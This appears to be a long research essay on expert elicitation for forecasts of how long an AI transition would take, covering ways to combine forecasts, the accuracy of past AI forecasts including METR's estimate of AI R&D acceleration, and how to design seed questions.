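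Granger Morgan, who has run many elicitations on climate change, made a similar case in 2014. His *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* recommends showing the range of experts' judgments, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view if the experts use very different models. It also recommends choosing experts to cover all the major perspectives rather than to form a representative sample.

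In a hypothetical panel with two equal camps, the fast camp's median for the length of the transition is 6 months and the slow camp's is 12 years. Each camp's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% range from a third of its median to three times its median. Averaging the two medians on that scale, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives about 2.4 years.

| | Under 1 year | 1 to 6 years | Over 6 years |
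|---|---|---|---|
| Fast camp | 85% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| Slow camp | under 0.1% | 15% | 85% |
| Quantile averaging on a log scale | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Linear pool | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |

Quantile averaging puts 82% of the probability between one and six years, though everyone on the panel thought that range unlikely. The fast camp sees about a 1% chance that the transition will last longer than 2.4 years, and the slow camp sees the same chance that it will be shorter than that. The linear pool keeps two peaks, one near each camp's median.

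But the linear pool's median is also 2.4 years, and it is very unstable. In a panel of ten, moving one member from the slow camp to the fast one lowers the median to 11 months, and moving one the other way raises it to 6.3 years. If organisers published only the median, their choice of a single panel member could change the headline figure by years.

Morgan especially opposes combining experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. Suppose the model divides the number of tenfold increases in effective compute needed for the transition by the number that occur each year. The fast camp thinks the transition needs one increase and that two occur each year, so it would take 6 months. The slow camp thinks it needs twelve and that one occurs each year, so it would take 12 years. If the organisers pool each input separately and draw from the pools independently, half the simulations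 will mix the camps' assumptions and give either one year or six years. Nobody on the panel expected either result. Running the model separately for each expert and combining only the results avoids this.

### Why decision-makers may still need one distribution

Risk analysts have practical reasons to combine experts' judgments. Clemen and Winkler (1999) explain that probabilistic risk analysis expresses uncertainty as distributions, and that analysts consult several experts to get as much information as possible. An official who receives two conflicting distributions still has to decide what to do, and any decision implies some view of how seriously to take each one.

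In the two-camp example, suppose a government is considering a measure that is worthwhile only if the chance of a transition in under a year is at least one in three. The government should go ahead if it gives the fast camp at least 39% of the weight. For a cheap measure that is worthwhile at a 5% chance, 6% of the weight is enough. If the organisers refuse to combine the forecasts, the official has to choose the weight, and probably knows less about the evidence than the integrator of an earthquake study would. The organisers can help without choosing a weight by publishing both distributions and the weight at which each decision would change.

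Cooke (2007) gives a different defense of combining experts' judgments. Structured elicitation uses the judgments as data for a decision, while scientists reach agreement through the scientific method. The people who commission a panel can agree on how to score and weight the experts before they know the result, and then use that result without any expert having to believe it. On this view, it doesn't matter that a linear pool represents nobody's opinion. The method still needs seed questions that distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, and these will be hard to find if the camps differ mainly about the distant future.

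Conditional questions can sometimes turn a deep disagreement into one about a single number. Morgan describes work on the cancer risk from formaldehyde in which experts judged how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. Experts on AI could similarly judge how likely it is that software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration. The two camps might agree that the transition would take about 6 months if software improvements are enough and about 12 years if they aren't. They would then disagree only about the probability of the first case, which the fast camp might put at 90% and the slow camp at 10%. A linear pool would be much easier to defend here, because both camps would recognise its two peaks and dispute only their sizes.

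## How well forecasts of AI progress have matched outcomes

Near-term questions can help a panel choose between a fast camp and a slow camp only if one camp forecasts the near future better. Enough forecasts of AI progress have now come due to check for such a difference. They also show whether forecasters are biased, meaning that most of them miss in the same direction, and whether their ranges are too narrow. A panel can correct for bias by shifting the forecasts in the opposite direction, but ranges that are too narrow need to be widened.

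### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of the answers were AI results that both the superforecasters and the experts had thought unlikely.

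| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in both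 fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot of technological progress.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it was more accurate than assuming trends would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Because both assume that progress won't accelerate, they would be a poor guide to the AI transition if it does.

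### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some experience in AI, typically five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys expected it.

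About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The starting values below include results for o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
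| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. By comparison, 36% to 57% of the 75% ranges that experts in Britain gave for COVID-19 in 2020 contained the outcome. Respondents who gave an optional range may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might have done worse.

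The worst forecast was for revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which even from that corrected figure would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. Some had doubted that a company would report such results about its own models, and several had made a similar argument about Cybench.

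### FrontierMath and the LEAP panel

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred math problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 2% when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and within a month OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. Among AI Digest's respondents, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result for those who answered before that announcement and about 10% above it for those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast was almost exactly right partly because these errors cancelled out.

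The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In May 2025, the Epoch AI article's author had expected it to clearly exceed 50% by December, and later attributed the overestimate partly to reading too much into o3. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was too low, and 97% for 2030. Most of the panel expected less than he did, and so expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025.

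Todd gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Even a forecaster who avoided both mistakes might have guessed too low. The best score for o3 in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%, and the ratio of solved to unsolved problems roughly tripled from that level by the end of 2025. If it had tripled again in 2026, the score would have reached 67% by December.

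Other LEAP forecasts were also too low. The outcomes below come from Todd and from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most expected 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
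| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the set had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the 15.

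A review partway through the forecast period is also more likely to find forecasts that were too low, because a forecast for December 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be an example.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

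### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They calculated each measure's rate of progress relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted.

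Their overall result was about 0.65. They raised it to about 0.75 in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.9. Some of the uncertainty comes from the averaging method. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

Results varied a lot between measures. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. For time horizons, the result was 1.04 or 0.66 depending on which curve counted as the prediction, because the group's original graph contained an error.

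The authors graded their own work, but they published every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet that others can check. The scenario followed the timeline they thought most likely at the time, which was faster than their median forecast, so a result somewhat below 1 does not mean their median was too fast.

If everything happened at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would take about a year and a half instead of one year. But most of the grading covers benchmarks, money and computing power, while the length of the transition depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is much harder to measure.

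### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside check on that acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

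The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR included unreleased models and dated them by when most employees got access, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR then compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
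| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Not everyone on the team agreed on the overall figure, which applies only to well-specified tasks.

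The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

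Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks. The company said these details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone forecasting the length of the transition, but outsiders cannot check it.

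Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. A company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Some of the progress credited to AI would then come from the extra compute.

Cotra's calculation makes a large contribution from AI look more plausible. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If people's work and computing power for experiments matter equally, research work has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The speed-up has to be larger after months of fast progress, because the easiest ideas are gone, so Cotra's rough figure is 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's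 staff put their speed-up at about 12. The two figures are close, but the polls are weak evidence and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling.

### The forecasts that missed it

Lifland and colleagues used this assessment to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model-based ones, had put the chance of a speed-up that large at under 4%. They estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had put overall progress at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

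The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress became twice as fast and AI accounted for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI sped up progress by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the factor is 1.2 if progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.4 if it was three times as fast. If progress doubled but AI's share was 50%, which Tadepalli's upper limit allows, the factor is 1.4. The August model would have missed by less if the true value were 1.2 or 1.4.

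One input, Kokotajlo's August estimate of how much AI sped up coding, may have been too low. His median was a twofold speed-up. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up in April, but he expected them to overestimate it, and a METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. If Cotra's figure of a tenfold speed-up for research work is roughly right, the staff's reports were more accurate than Kokotajlo's estimate.

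Lifland and colleagues had also estimated when the automated coder would arrive, using time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, but they still made a large error in estimating how much AI was already speeding up research.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and pointed out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

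Even people with the same internal data can disagree about current AI progress. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

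### Who was too slow, and who was too sure

Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and revenue. In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and even AI experts expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

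The bias does not extend to AI's effects on society. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology threefold, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment. If a panel's higher milestone is a change in the economy, experience with benchmarks therefore gives little reason to expect the panel to overestimate how long the transition will take.

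Raising all forecasts of AI's abilities would not reliably make them more accurate. It would have improved AI Digest's forecast for Cybench but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. The size of the correction needed also varies by group. For FrontierMath, the forecasts of LEAP's panelists needed a large increase, while those of AI Digest's respondents needed almost none.

There is less evidence on whether forecasters' ranges are too narrow, because many published comparisons give only medians. AI Digest's respondents gave ranges of about the right width overall, but only 58% of their revenue ranges contained the actual figure. Shifting the ranges, without widening them, could have fixed many of those misses. Todd's five scored forecasts for LEAP show a similar problem, though the sample is very small. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges, and the other two were above them.

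### Near-term accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-term accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-term forecasts are most credible.

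The accuracy scores covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a relationship between accuracy on AI and views about AI might not have shown up in them. The AI Digest survey is a more direct test. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean accuracy score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks (higher is better), while those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059. The difference was small compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

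Nine in ten respondents to that survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so the survey offers little basis for comparing people who expect it soon with people who expect it late in the century.

The group that expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI notes that people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. This is another reason why forecasters' accuracy might not be related to their long-run views. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that advanced AI is decades away, disagrees with Lifland largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

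### Scoring a miss that everyone shares

When most forecasters are too low on many questions at once, their errors may share a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of ability sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Forecasters who didn't foresee those models could have been wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue for the same reason.

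In the tournament, for example, if the four AI results in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results had a single cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The same forecasts would suggest very poor judgment in the first case, but only bad luck or somewhat too much confidence in the second.

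Bias also lowers the calibration score in Cooke's classical model, even when every range contains the truth. Suppose ten true values all fall between an expert's median and 95th percentile. The calibration score is 0.001, which would normally give the expert almost no weight. If the ten questions are so correlated that they provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the score is 0.36, which is no good reason to reject the expert.

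When most forecasters are surprised in the same direction, organisers can also give too much weight to the wrong people. Someone who always expects fast progress will score well in a year like 2026 without understanding why progress was fast. The same person would have done badly on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, so organisers need outcomes that were slower than expected as well as faster ones before they treat that person as a good forecaster.

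Pooling forecasts is less useful when experts all err in the same direction. It worked in Cooke's studies because overconfident experts missed in different directions. AI Digest's median forecast for Cybench came from 345 people and was still 20 percentage points too low. Another thousand respondents from the same community would probably not have brought it much closer.

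## Seed questions for forecasts of transition length

A panel on transition length needs seed questions that show how well experts judge their own uncertainty. The AI questions in existing surveys are not always suitable, because people wrote most of them to find out the answers.

### What makes a good seed

*Elicitation in the classical model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018), a chapter of *Elicitation* (Dias, Morton and Quigley, 2018), has the most detailed guidance on seed questions. It draws mostly on experience, because there is very little research on what makes a good seed.

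Seed questions should come from the experts' own field, but some targets are too new for that. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe a study of a parasite in a species of oyster, a new combination for which data were lacking. The organisers instead asked seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and about another parasite in the same species. Seed questions for transition length will likewise have to come from closely related subjects. Quigley and colleagues find such questions acceptable because people who are well calibrated on their own subject are usually well calibrated on adjacent ones.

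Experts must not be able to remember or look up the answer to a seed question. Colson (2016), in *How to conduct a classical model study*, warns against almanac questions and anything a search engine could answer. AI assistants have made suitable questions harder to write, since they can find and combine published figures within minutes. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator on the call when an expert answers a seed question about the past remotely.

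The answer to a seed question also has to become available while the study is running. For a study of invasive carp, organisers asked 11 experts about fish stocks and catches in Lake Erie, then took the correct answers from a yearly report that had not yet been published when the experts responded.

The answers to the seed questions also shouldn't all depend on the same hidden cause, such as a new training method that could raise every benchmark score on the list.

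Finally, a seed should require the same kind of reasoning as the target. Hanea and Nane recommend using exactly the same format for both, because skill at one kind of judgment may not transfer to another. In two studies, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. If the target is a number of months, the seeds should ideally be numbers of months too. But if organisers ask how long something will take and it hasn't happened by the end of the study, they may be unable to score the answer. Asking what value a quantity will have on a fixed date is more practical, though less like the target.

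Recommendations range from 8 to 20 seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions.

The table compares five kinds of seed question. All five can provide answers within a study of a few months, so the table leaves out that criterion.

| Kind of seed | From the field | Hidden from experts | Separate causes | Reasoning like the target's |
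|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished measurements | Yes | Yes, except from insiders | Partly | Closest |
| Near-term results | Yes | Yes | Often not | Partly |
| Past intervals in one domain | Partly | Only if obscure | Mostly | Partly |
| Inputs to research | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Technology adoption | Neighbouring field | Only if obscure or in the future | Mostly | Weak |

The examples below are for a panel that answers in early 2027 and ends its study in July. Experts would give the usual three percentiles for each.

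### Measurements that nobody has published

With help from AI companies and evaluators, organisers could ask about unpublished data on how much AI speeds up research:

- How many times as much code per day did the average contributor at Anthropic merge in January 2027 as before the company used AI?
- In METR's most recent unpublished trial of software developers, how many times as fast did they complete tasks with AI as without it?
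- Software maintainers reviewed changes that AI agents had written and that had passed automatic tests. What percentage would they have accepted?

Published figures give experts a starting point without revealing the answers. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code merged per day. *Notes* also reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. These quantities can change quickly. In surveys that Lifland and colleagues cite, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up of their coding at 1.25 times, and seven months later at four times.

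Each question has to specify a measurement, because different measures of "speed-up" give very different answers. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's output. METR's trial of developers found a much smaller speed-up, but METR thought this result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An expert who knows about a trial's bias can still predict its result well.

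The main difficulty is getting the data. A company might share only figures that make it look good, or refuse to let the organisers publish the answers. Experts who work there may already know the figures, so they would need different seed questions. Organisers could ask an evaluator such as METR to choose the measurements and hold the answers until everyone has responded.

### Results due within months

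Near-term results are the easiest seeds to write:

- What will be the longest time horizon at 80% success, in hours, that METR has published for any AI system by 30 June 2027?
- What will be the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2027, in billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's first estimate for that month?
- What will be the highest average score on WeirdML V2 on 30 June 2027, in per cent?

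Experts can't look up the answers to these questions, but if the survey stays open too long, a new result may help those who respond late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered after that knew the final figure would be at least that high, while earlier respondents started from a record of 1.5 hours. Organisers should collect all the answers before the next expected release.

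Benchmarks that AI has nearly solved make poor seed questions. Hanea and Nane note that when the answer is an extreme percentage, experts may give 100% as their 95th percentile, which leaves no room for the 5% chance of a higher value. Small benchmarks cause a similar problem. On LEAP's 15-problem version of LiveCodeBench Pro, each extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points, so an expert's percentiles may all fall on one or two possible scores.

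### From skilled people to the best

Seed questions about past intervals most resemble the target question, because they cover how long AI took to go from matching skilled people to matching or surpassing the best.

| Domain | Lower milestone | Higher milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Thought beats the grandmaster Bent Larsen, November 1988 | Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, May 1997 | 8.5 years |
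| Go | AlphaGo beats the European champion, Fan Hui, October 2015 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, May 2017 | 19 months |
| Mathematics | AlphaProof reaches silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem, September 2026 | 26 months |

The mathematics row starts at the level of very good school students. AlphaProof solved four of the six IMO problems in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* The row ends with a different kind of test, a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

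The choice of milestones affects these intervals as much as it affects the target. In chess, the interval is 14 years if it starts in 1983, when the computer Belle reached a master's rating. In Go, it is five months if it ends with AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

The dates in the table are too famous to use as seeds, since many AI researchers know them by heart. Quigley and colleagues suggest looking for unfamiliar features of standard databases, as organisers did when they asked nutrition experts about obscure details of large surveys of children. Organisers of an AI panel could ask:

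- On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, how many years passed between the first year-end list with a program rated above 2,400 and the first with one above 2,900?
- On the tasks in RE-Bench where AI has beaten the best human score, how many months on average did it take to get there after matching the median human expert?

The RE-Bench question is particularly useful because its tasks come from AI research and answering it takes some calculation. However, it covers only tasks on which AI has beaten the best score. Longer intervals are more likely to be unfinished, so the average of the finished ones tends to be too short. This bias doesn't matter for scoring experts if the question states the restriction, but it would matter if somebody used the average to estimate the transition's length.

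The histories of chess and Go also lack the feedback that could make the transition very fast. Chess computers did not design better chess computers, and although AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, people designed its learning method. AI was already speeding up its own development by the time it solved famous problems in mathematics, so the mathematics interval is the most relevant of the three.

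### Inputs to research

Organisers could also ask about the computing power and ideas that go into AI research:

- What revenue will Nvidia report from data centres for its quarter ending in April 2027, in billions of dollars?
- In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, what will be the record on 30 June 2027, in seconds?
- What share of the time cut from that record during 2026 came from changes that AI agents proposed?

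Nvidia's revenue depends on factories, financing and export rules, which mostly don't affect benchmark scores. But the company publishes a forecast for each quarter, and experts who copy it may do well without understanding much about AI. Organisers could instead ask about a quarter that Nvidia hasn't yet forecast, if the study can wait for the result.

The NanoGPT questions are closer to the dispute about transition length, because progress in the contest depends on whether new ideas are getting harder to find and how much AI helps find them. The third question is about the past, but answering it would require a new analysis like METR's from April 2026, which examined what people and agents had contributed to the record. A contest on a small model may still be a poor guide to research at a company that trains much larger ones.

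### How quickly people adopt technology

Seeds about adoption would suit a panel whose higher milestone is a change in the economy:

- In the US agricultural censuses, how many years passed between the first in which at least 10% of farms had a tractor and the first in which at least half did?
- What percentage of US businesses will report using AI in the last Census Bureau survey published before 30 June 2027?

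The tractor question is about the past and about a neighbouring field, a combination that Hanea and Nane call a last resort. An economic historian could answer it well while knowing little about AI research. The Census Bureau question is better because experts can't look up the answer, but it is still about how people use AI rather than how capable AI becomes.

If the target is the time from automated coder to superintelligence, one such seed question is enough, because more would give weight to knowledge that hardly matters for it. If the target ends with something such as a doubling of world energy use, three or four would be reasonable.

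### When both sides expect the same next year

The main objection to all these seeds, which the adversarial collaboration raised, is that people with opposite long-run views may make similar forecasts for the next few years. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the contributors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade say progress will be continuous and will accelerate rapidly only around the time AI automates AI research. Until then, their forecasts need not differ much from those of people who expect no such acceleration.

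The LEAP survey shows how similar near-term forecasts can be.

| | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The median forecasts of superforecasters and the public differed by half an hour for 2026, but by nine years for the date of an 8-hour horizon. Suppose each group's forecast for 2026 is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% range from half its median to twice its median. A result of 7 hours would greatly surprise both groups, but would be only about twice as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the public's. A result of just over 3 hours would hardly favour either forecast.

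A likelihood ratio measures how much a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the odds of the first view against the second by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose somebody thinks the fast view is a tenth as likely as the slow one, and the result of each seed question is twice as likely under the fast view as under the slow one.

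| Independent seeds favouring the fast view | Odds of fast to slow | Probability of the fast view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 to 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 1 to 1.25 | 44% |
| 4 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

It takes four such results to pass even odds, assuming, as in the table, that none goes the other way. Suppose each seed is a yes-or-no event with a 40% chance under the fast view and a 20% chance under the slow one. When the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 80, so the odds of the fast view fall by a quarter. Even if the fast view is right, most of these events won't happen, so it would typically take about 22 independent seeds to bring odds of 1 to 10 up to even.

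Paul Christiano described a real example, his wager with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and this result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A failure would have improved Christiano's odds by only about 10%.

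Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differed by only a factor of two, but Christiano had expected an AI gold medal to raise his probability of a very fast transition from 30% to 50%. He also said, however, that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two had looked for a disagreement that would reveal more about how AI progresses, but found none that would be settled in time. They did disagree about whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before AI transformed everything, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only just before the transformation.

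### Searching for more informative questions

Few near-term questions would narrow a deep disagreement, as the adversarial collaboration also found. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find better ones. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would change that probability. They gave the new probability if the event happened, then repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how a forecast would change after an event.

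The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all of them and more careful ones on the most promising. The researchers then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. They expressed it as a percentage of the largest possible reduction. A question scores low if the event it asks about is extremely unlikely, however dramatic, or would barely change the person's forecast.

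| Question for about 2030 | Average value to superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Do AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel or the internet? | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years? | 1.68% |
| Does a computer pass the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor? | 0.27% |
| Does AI buy things autonomously? | 0.02% |

The Turing test question was one of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites, and the other three came from the interviews. On average, the interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Good questions can still be hard to recognise. The experts ranked the autonomous purchasing question second among those for 2030, while the superforecasters ranked it last.

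But nine times a very small number is still small. Among the experts, the questions for 2030 had an average value of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for those that would be settled between 2050 and 2070. Each question had only four to six experts, so one extreme answer could dominate an average. Still, the pattern suggests that an organiser who needs answers within six months will struggle to find valuable questions.

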